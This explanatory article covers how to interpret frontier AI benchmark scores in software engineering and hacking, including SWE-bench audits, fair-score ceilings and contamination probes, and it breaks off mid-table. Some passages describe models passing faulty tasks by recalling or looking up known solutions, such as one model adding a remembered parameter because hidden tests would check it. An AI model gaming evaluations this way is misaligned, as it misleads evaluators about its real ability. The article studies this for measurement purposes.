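# How to read frontier AI models' benchmark scores in software engineering and cybersecurity

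## What a reported score consists of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. When a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores. Scores for writing software and for finding or exploiting security flaws get much of the attention. Outside evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, also run their own tests. The scores matter for safety as well as sales. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes skill at unsupervised software engineering as a key component of one of the risk levels in the company's safety framework.

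On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking abilities, Anthropic let only selected partners use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, gives Mythos Preview 93.9% on a benchmark named SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best. Each score measures a model working in a particular set-up, rather than the model alone, and much of that set-up is described in captions and footnotes.

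### The parts of a score

A reported score depends on the model, harness, task set, grader, budget and number of attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks and concluded that scores are "protocol-dependent". The same model scores differently when the evaluator changes how long the model may work or how many times it may answer.

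The model behind a score is a particular checkpoint, run with particular safeguards and at a particular reasoning effort. Checkpoints are versions of a model that developers save during training. The AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and both results go by that name. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier one failed to finish a simulated network named Cooling Tower. The newer one, according to McFadyen and colleagues, was the first model to finish both of the institute's networks. Safeguards are the refusal training and filters that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful requests, and a model that refuses a hacking task scores nothing on it. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks in writing before it acts.

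A language model by itself only produces text. To edit files or attack a server, it needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), which is software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses that paying customers also use. In 2024 OpenAI noted that nominally the same model, GPT-4, scored 2.7% on a 300-task version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

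A reported score applies to a particular version of a benchmark's task set, and sometimes to only a selection of its tasks. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 tasks in one hacking benchmark because its infrastructure could not handle the rest. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

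Anthropic defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance", where an agent is a model running in a harness. For coding, the grader is usually a set of automated tests. For hacking, it often checks whether the model has obtained a secret string. For free-text answers, it may be another language model. The score should depend on the actual outcome, regardless of what the model reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

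Evaluators limit each attempt with a budget of turns, clock time or tokens. Tokens are word fragments, and a token budget counts both those the model reads and those it writes. The first published runs of SWE-bench Pro limited every model to 50 turns. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 30 million tokens per attempt on the same benchmark, and 100 million on a simulated network. When a model fails under a tight budget, the only reason may be that the budget ran out.

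Two common measures are pass@1, the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced today's way of estimating pass@k, includes three sample problems that an early coding model solved in a single attempt 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. In ten independent attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the first problem at least once, and would solve the second about 84% of the time and the third about 5% of the time.

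Five runs of a benchmark can be reported as either pass@1 or pass@5. If a model solves a task in two of five attempts, that task counts as 0.4 in pass@1, which averages over the attempts, and as 1 in pass@5, which requires only one success. Anthropic's 93.9% is an average over five trials, so it is a pass@1 score. The distinction can blur because, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, some harnesses generate several candidate solutions and submit the best. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within one attempt, and in half of their coding runs they told the model after each answer whether it was right.

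### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the coding tasks in *SWE-bench* from existing work on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug opens an issue describing it. Someone proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

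One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error about a variable that had no value yet. The model receives that report and the whole repository as it stood before the repair, but not the tests or the human-written repair (the reference solution, or "gold patch"). It has to find the function in a codebase that typically runs to thousands of files, work out why it crashes, and edit the code.

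The grader then applies the edit and runs two groups of hidden tests. In the SymPy case, a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code, calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that it returns the correct expression. The pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, check that behaviour that already worked still works; Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 per task. Every test in both groups must pass, so a model that fixes the crash but breaks an unrelated function gets no credit for the task. The score is the percentage of tasks passed.

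The grader never compares the model's code with the reference solution, so a quite different repair is fine as long as it passes the tests. The score therefore depends heavily on those tests, which come from the original pull request, whose author wrote them to check one particular repair rather than to grade other people's. A sound repair can fail over a detail missing from the issue, and an unsound one can pass because, as Brand and Denain note, it may introduce new bugs that the existing tests do not cover.

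### How the coding benchmarks differ

In 2023, the best model on the original SWE-bench, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools and wrote its changes from files that a search program had selected. Today's scores are higher partly because harnesses have improved and partly because the task set has changed.

SWE-bench Verified dates from August 2024. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people labelling each one. If any of the three found the issue seriously vague or the tests seriously unfair, OpenAI removed the task. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the remainder. By the reviewers' estimates, which Brand and Denain summarise, 39% of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, another 52% would take less than an hour, and only three tasks would take more than four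 hours. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and 87% are bug fixes. A score of 93.9% is therefore a success rate on mostly short repairs to well-known Python projects. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

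The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to have longer tasks that are harder to memorise (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). It excludes edits of ten lines or fewer. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench, and the tasks are no longer all in Python. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where the hidden tests depend on particular function or class names, gave the model those names. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can build something large to a clear specification, with little of the guesswork that vague requests bring to real projects.

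SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three groups: 731 public ones, 858 that Scale AI holds back as a check, and 276 from the private code of start-up companies. The public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, which make it legally harder to use the code to train a commercial model. Scores can differ greatly between groups. In the first published results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the start-up tasks. Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview are for the public tasks.

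A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a packaged computing environment and a test script, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The model works by typing commands, as a system administrator would. The benchmark contains no GitHub issues. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) presented the second version as harder and better checked than the first. The maintainers then repaired 28 of its 89 tasks to make version 2.1, and most of the models they reran scored higher (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks, and Terminal-Bench reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 33.8% on them, down from 83.8%.

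A Terminal-Bench score is therefore nearly useless without its version number. The maintainers have since changed the numbering to show how each update affects old scores. From version 4.0 on, a change in the first number means that evaluators must rerun the models. According to Terminal-Bench, a change in the second requires only regrading the old runs. After a change in the third, the old scores remain valid.

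### Four kinds of hacking test

Security benchmarks differ more from one another than coding benchmarks do, because they start the model at different points of an attack.

- In a capture-the-flag task the model solves a security puzzle by breaking into a system and retrieving a secret string, the flag; *Cybench* (2024) gathers 40 of these from four competitions.
- To reproduce a known flaw, the model reads a description of it along with the unrepaired code and writes an input that triggers it, as in the 1,507 tasks of *CyberGym* (2025).
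- Exploit development begins with such an input already in hand: Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, supply one for each of 898 real flaws, and the model must turn it into an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to make a system do what it should not.
- A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can try an attack of many steps, such as the AI Security Institute's The Last Ones, whose 32 steps would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

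### The Mythos Preview scores

The coding rows of Anthropic's April 2026 table include SWE-bench Multilingual, which applies the SWE-bench format to nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots and design sketches to the issues.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 80.6% | – | 93.9% |
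| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | – | – | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | – | – | 59% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% | 68.5% | 75.1% | 82% |

Mythos Preview ran at maximum reasoning effort, and each of its scores is an average over five trials. On Terminal-Bench, the model ran each of the 89 tasks five times, for 445 runs in total, with a budget of one million tokens per task. The scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from other companies' documents or public leaderboards, and Anthropic warns that OpenAI used a specialised harness for its Terminal-Bench score. The hacking tests in the same system card ran at default effort. Scores have changed only a little with later models. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

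Measured in tasks rather than percentages, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is about 65 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, about 178 out of 731 on SWE-bench Pro, and about 15 out of 89 on Terminal-Bench. There are six possible explanations for the extra tasks, and several can hold at once, each for a share of the tasks. The natural explanation, and Anthropic's, is that Mythos Preview is a much better programmer.

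Some tasks may be faulty, so that correct work fails. These faults give a benchmark a ceiling, the highest score a model could fairly reach. When the top models all score close to the ceiling, the benchmark is saturated, meaning its scores no longer show which model is better. One model may then lead partly because it happened to guess a detail that a faulty test checks for.

A model may also answer from memory because of training contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in its training data. Any benchmark built from public code is vulnerable to this. A model that doesn't remember a task can still use answer lookup, which means finding the known solution during the test, on the web or in the supplied files, instead of working it out.

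A score also depends on chance, because models do not produce the same work twice. Mythos Preview's scores on SWE-bench Multimodal ranged from 56.4% to 61.4% across trials run under the same conditions. Test conditions can affect a score even more. When Anthropic reran Terminal-Bench with the fixes then available for version 2.1 and time limits about four times as long, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%.

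## Finding the highest score a benchmark can fairly give

A flawless programmer would not score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, because some of its hidden tests reject correct code. Whether programming skill alone could produce Mythos Preview's 93.9% depends on how many tasks have such tests. To find out, people or AI agents have to audit the tasks by comparing what the instructions require with what the tests check.

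### How hidden tests misjudge code

One SWE-bench Verified task, pylint-4551, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. In the task's issue, a user complains that a companion program for drawing diagrams of code ignores type hints (notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds). The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If a model makes the program read type hints correctly but calls its function something else, the test file fails to load and the model gets no credit. OpenAI calls such tests narrow because they enforce one way of writing the fix.

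Other tests are too wide because they check for features the task description doesn't mention. The task sympy-18199 concerns the function `nthroot_mod`, which solves xⁿ = a modulo p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this and two other reported problems in the same function. The model receives only one of the three reports, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the problem described and then failed the tests for the other two.

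SWE-bench Pro adds requirements and function names to each task, which are meant to prevent such failures, but the added text can contradict the tests. In one task, the model must write code that turns table-of-contents entries into formatted text. The instructions specify the spacing character by character, and their examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

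Tests can also be too weak. If they check only part of a requested feature, an incomplete solution passes. Weak tests inflate scores, but they don't lower the highest score a model can fairly get, since correct work still passes.

### Three audits

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, chosen because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Of the 138, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other faults. All of these tasks had passed OpenAI's 2024 review. Some faults are probably much easier to notice once a strong model keeps failing a task for no obvious reason.

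The second audit covered SWE-bench Pro. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explained in July 2026, an automated filter went through the 731 public tasks, looking at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731).
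- Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%).

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which was then five months old. The two reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so any faulty tasks the filter missed would add to that share.

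*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the third audit, which examined Terminal-Bench 2.0. One AI agent collected evidence from the task files, earlier runs and users' complaints. A second identified the fault and drafted a repair, and a third challenged that diagnosis and reran the reference solution. Human maintainers decided what to change and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, although the benchmark had gone through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release.

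In 57% of the 28 tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task's tests, for example, required the model to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but this requirement wasn't in the instructions. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website that the task relied on. Buchanan and colleagues call this drift. Because of it, the highest score a benchmark can fairly give may fall over time even if nobody changes the tasks. In 29%, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight for valid solutions to finish reliably. Some tasks had more than one fault.

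Audits contain errors too. Buchanan and colleagues compared the tasks their agents flagged with the final list of repairs. Only 57.1% of the flagged tasks were on the list, and the agents missed more than a quarter of the tasks that maintainers repaired.

### Working out the ceiling

In SWE-bench Verified, 82 tasks have known faults (59.4% of 138), which is 16.4% of the full 500. The other 418 have no known fault, so the highest fair score is about 83.6%. Point Estimate's blog post *How good is Mythos?* made this calculation in May 2026 and pointed out that Mythos Preview had scored well above this limit.

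A score of 93.9% means that the model failed about 30 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those were faulty tasks, the model passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. If it failed any sound tasks, it passed more of the faulty ones. Mythos 5, which scored 95.5% in June, failed about 22 tasks and so passed at least 59 faulty ones.

Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, or 404 tasks, just below the ceiling. If all 404 were sound, a better model could gain only 14 more sound tasks. Mythos Preview passed about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6, so at least 51 of those would have been tasks that the auditors considered close to impossible. That minimum would be lower if Opus 4.6 had also passed some faulty tasks.

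The 59.4% fault rate is too high to apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited tasks that a good model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. Applied to all 500 tasks, the rate would make 297 of them faulty and put the ceiling near 41%, yet o3 consistently solved the 362 tasks outside the audit, which are 72% of the benchmark. The figure to use for the whole benchmark is the count of 82 faulty tasks. That count may be nearly complete for tests that reject correct work, since o3 could hardly have passed many of those consistently unless it remembered the answers. It doesn't show how many of the other 362 tasks have weak tests.

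The percentages for SWE-bench Pro already refer to all 731 tasks, so subtracting the broken tasks from 100% gives a ceiling of 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. But these counts include tasks whose only known fault is a weak test, which a correct solution would pass. According to OpenAI, weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) by the agents' review and 9.4% (about 69 tasks) by the engineers'. If those tasks are not counted as broken, the two ceilings nearly agree, at about 77% and 75%.

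| Tasks counted as broken in SWE-bench Pro | Number | Highest fair score | Broken tasks Mythos Preview passed (score 77.8%) | Broken tasks Mythos 5 passed (score 80.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' count | 200 | 72.6% | at least 38 | at least 56 |
| Engineers' count | 249 | 65.9% | at least 87 | at least 105 |
| Agents' count, without weak tests | 170 | 76.7% | at least 8 | at least 26 |
| Engineers' count, without weak tests | 180 | 75.4% | at least 18 | at least 36 |

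The lower two rows give a better estimate of the highest fair score, though it may be slightly too high because the engineers often found several faults in one task. Some tasks with weak tests may therefore also reject correct work.

This subtraction does not work for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Removing the 28 faulty tasks from the total of 89 would put the ceiling at 68.5%, but Mythos Preview scored 82%, so it must have passed at least 12 of them. A model can pass such tasks fairly, because a tight memory limit may stop one valid approach but not another, or cause failures on only some attempts. Subtraction gives a meaningful ceiling only if the faults block nearly all correct solutions.

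### What a score above the ceiling can mean

Even on SWE-bench Verified, the highest fair score is only an approximate limit. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model may occasionally pass one legitimately.

A model can pass an unfair test by remembering details that the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A human programmer who knew Django's later versions could have done the same, so this is not quite the same as memorizing the benchmark's answers. In a separate check, however, OpenAI found that models from three companies could recite parts of the solutions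 to some tasks from memory. A model with web access could also look up the missing name during the test.

Some passes may be good guesses. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, and a model that names functions the way Pylint's maintainers do might well choose it. A thorough model might also notice the other two problems in `nthroot_mod` and fix them without being asked. Both would reflect some skill, although the unrequested fixes could annoy a user who wanted a small change.

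A guess is much less likely to explain a pass on the one-space task from SWE-bench Pro, because a model can pass it only by departing from its instructions. It would therefore help to know which faulty tasks a model passed, as well as how many, but developers rarely publish results in that much detail.

The auditors may also have been too strict. A detail missing from the instructions may be obvious from nearby code, which is why OpenAI let the agents reviewing SWE-bench Pro see the code. The agents' and engineers' counts of flawed tasks still differed by 49.

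Anthropic says that memorisation is not a primary explanation for Mythos Preview's improvement on the SWE-bench benchmarks. Point Estimate considers this "likely incompatible" with the faults in SWE-bench Verified. The arithmetic alone is not enough to support that conclusion. It shows that at least 51 passes need some explanation besides following the instructions, but not how many came from memory, lookup, guessing or mistakes in the audit. Guesses and audit errors could account for all of Mythos Preview's excess of roughly 8 to 18 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, but it is harder to believe that they account for 51 out of 82 on SWE-bench Verified.

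### When rankings survive faulty tasks

A faulty task that every model fails lowers all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Faults can therefore make scores very inaccurate measures of ability without changing the ranking much. Terminal-Bench is a good test of this because Buchanan and colleagues ran the same 19 agents on it before and after the repairs.

Most scores rose after the repairs, with the largest gain, 12.1 points, going to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, according to Terminal-Bench. Five tasks went from pass rates of at most 15% to over 50% and made up about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Some repairs made tasks stricter by removing credit for wrong solutions. The two weakest agents scored lower afterwards. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that such agents would rarely solve anyway.

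The ranking changed far less. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is how many places each one moved. The result was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, or 2.5 per agent, so a typical agent moved one or two places. None moved more than three.

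Large gaps between agents are more reliable than small ones. The agents' scores ranged from below 40% to far higher, and repairs that changed scores by a few points could not reverse gaps that large. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places because the repairs raised its score more than its rivals' scores. Near the top, where models are often only a few points apart, a move of three places can decide which company's model comes first.

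The result also doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified scores above the ceiling. The faults in Terminal-Bench mostly kept agents from showing what they could do until the tasks were repaired. But once models have passed nearly all the sound tasks in a benchmark, their ranking depends on which of them passes more of the faulty ones. A model might then lead because it has memorized more open-source code.

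### Saturation and stalled scores

A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. In the six months before OpenAI's February audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. A score of 80.9% is about 404 of the 500 tasks, and only 418 were sound, so models had almost no room left to improve fairly, and progress in coding appeared to slow.

As models get better, faulty tasks make up a growing share of their failures. They were 59% of the tasks o3 had trouble with. Opus 4.6 failed 96 tasks, and if those included all 82 faulty ones, faulty tasks were 85% of its failures. A large improvement in ability may then add only a point or two to the score. Point Estimate notes that models became much more useful for real coding while scores plateaued, but it doesn't measure this.

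A sudden jump after a plateau is just as easy to misread. Point Estimate calculated that Mythos Preview's score was ten months ahead of the earlier trend on SWE-bench Verified, but only about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The jump on Verified looked bigger because the long plateau had flattened the trend line. The new score is also above the highest score the benchmark can fairly give, so ten months is a poor estimate of how far ahead the model was in programming.

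Terminal-Bench's maintainers call a task saturated if all the latest models, including the smaller ones in each family, solve it in five out of five attempts. For version 4.0, they removed two tasks for this reason and six others because of refusals, publicly available solutions or unresolved technical problems. They also fixed 19 tasks and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

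For a whole benchmark, a common warning sign is that very different models get nearly the same score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes these results:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% |
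| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% |

The six models' scores span almost 39 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but are all within seven points of each other on DeepSWE. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by far the weakest on Terminal-Bench, is 0.3 points behind the leader on DeepSWE, and four of the six models score between 72.7% and 74.1%. The highest score DeepSWE can fairly give may be not far above that, or the models may be about equally good at its tasks. To find out, someone would have to audit the tasks that all six models fail.

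### Which coding benchmarks developers still report

OpenAI has dropped SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The coding results in its GPT-6 Astra announcement come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, two versions of FrontierCode 1.1 from the AI company Cognition, an internal set of database migration tasks and an index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, it cited FrontierCode 2.0. The two models scored within half a point of each other on it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

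Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench scores for longer. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 still included both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, as the table in R&D World shows. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had come out four months earlier, but the audit of SWE-bench Pro had not yet appeared. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were only 1.6 points, or eight tasks, apart on SWE-bench Verified. By September, Anthropic was also using Terminal-Bench 4.0 and reported a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1, according to Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026).

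The older Terminal-Bench versions did not stay in use for long. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced version 2.0, reported that frontier models scored below 65% on it. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on the repaired version 2.1, according to the data company Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Snorkel AI and the outside evaluator Vals AI now both list the benchmark as archived.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of collecting tasks from old pull requests. It also expects benchmark faults to be easier to find, because AI agents can inspect far more tests and failed attempts than human reviewers can. Meanwhile, AI developers replace benchmarks so quickly that scores published a few months apart often have no test in common. OpenAI's September table shares no benchmark version with Anthropic's April coding table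 for Mythos Preview.

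## Checking whether the model saw the answers in training

SWE-bench Verified scores have risen well past the benchmark's fair ceiling of about 83.6%. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro (96.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (96.2%). Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's auditors had found faulty. Good guessing is unlikely to explain such high scores by models from three companies. Training contamination is the obvious possible explanation. Outsiders rarely see what a model was trained on, so they have to look for signs of contamination in its behaviour.

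### How answers get into training data

The current version of Django includes the fixes for its SWE-bench tasks, so a company that collects Django's code to train a model collects those fixes too. GitHub also shows the original issues, discussions and tests, and Django's release notes describe the changes in plain English. A model could therefore learn many of the answers even if its developer removed every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

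A benchmark can also enter training data through copies. OpenAI recommends putting benchmark files behind a password and says developers should strictly filter out files with canary strings, unique pieces of text that mark a file as test material. Neither precaution helps much once someone has copied the questions elsewhere. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about pictures, in its training data, mostly from textbooks, homework-help sites and other documents that repackaged the original material. It left that benchmark out of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic also filters SWE-bench material out of its training data, but it still saw signs of memorisation in all three versions of SWE-bench it checked.

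A model can benefit from having seen an answer in training without remembering the whole solution. GPT-5.2, for example, recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter, reasoned that the code it was working on might be older than the parameter, and decided to add it because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The task fails without that name, but the model could have written the rest of the code itself, so comparing its solution with the reference might show nothing suspicious.

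Contamination doesn't always raise a score either. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It then altered 100 of them, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. So finding answers in the training data doesn't prove the model can recall them, and a model that can recall an answer might have solved the task anyway.

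### Asking the model for the solution

In February 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference solution and hidden tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and could write the first words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself.

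Some replies are hard to explain except by memorization. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce a Django fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library. GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of one sentence from the task description, and produced the exact condition the original programmer had added.

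OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks each model could reproduce, so its probe doesn't show how many points memorization adds to a score. It also doesn't show whose training data is cleanest. OpenAI chose the three models because they were not reasoning models and acknowledges that they probably differ in ability. A model that reproduces nothing in 15 turns may still draw on memorized material when given the actual code. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

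*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026) reports leakage rates for SWE-bench Verified. Each model was first given only a task's ID and a few fragments of the issue. Human experts judged its replies and decided whether to reveal more fragments or ask for more concrete details. They recorded whether the model recalled nothing valid, file or function names, the logic of the repair, or actual content from the reference solution or tests. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled content from the solution or tests on more than 18%.

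The 18% is the stronger evidence because a well-informed programmer might guess the right file from a few fragments of an issue, but would rarely guess the text of a hidden test. The 18% amounts to at least 90 tasks, more than the 82 known to be faulty, though they may not be the same tasks.

### Asking for facts the prompt does not contain

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models for memorization. Each model was given the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing, without seeing the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file, with its exact path, for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

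Some of that is ordinary knowledge. A programmer who knows Django well could often name the file too, and about a quarter of the issues mention it. So Liang and colleagues ran the same test on other SWE-bench tasks, on newer issues from the same projects, and on issues from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch. When they excluded issues that mention a file path or an import, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 63% on the other SWE-bench tasks, 50% on the newer issues and 47% on the other projects.

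The drop from 70% to 50% is the strongest evidence that o3 saw the answers in training, because general knowledge of a project should help about equally with its old and new issues. But the newer issues may have been harder to match to a file, or may have involved files that didn't exist when o3 was trained. Knowing the file in advance also may not raise benchmark scores much, because a model can search the code during the test.

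Two further tests came closer to the solutions:

- The researchers deleted the functions that the original repair had changed and asked models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's code matched the reference solution. On newer issues from the same projects, 18.2% did.
- They showed models only the code just before a changed passage and asked them to continue. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, while o3-mini, the lowest scorer, did so in 11.7%.

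An exact match is weak evidence that a model saw the answer in training if the change is a single obvious line. For the deleted functions, the researchers compared the models' code with both the old, buggy version and the repaired one. The Claude models' code was closer to the repaired version on SWE-bench Verified, but on newer issues most models' code was closer to the buggy version. This suggests that the Claude models had seen the older repairs, and not just a lot of code from those projects.

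All of these models are from 2024 and 2025, so the study can't show what Mythos Preview has memorized. But in the continuation test, the rate of exact matches rose with each new Claude model, from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Opus 4.

### Scoring the model on newer tasks

A model can't remember a repair that was written after its training ended. SWE-rebench (2026) therefore collects new tasks from GitHub and lets readers choose the period they come from. It flags a model's result if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. By spring 2026 the collection was growing in larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes an update with 110 new tasks from March, April and part of May. The dataset's page on Harbor, a platform for running benchmarks, lists 860 tasks.

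In April, the leaderboard showed these results on 57 tasks from early 2026:

| Model | SWE-rebench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 64.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | – |

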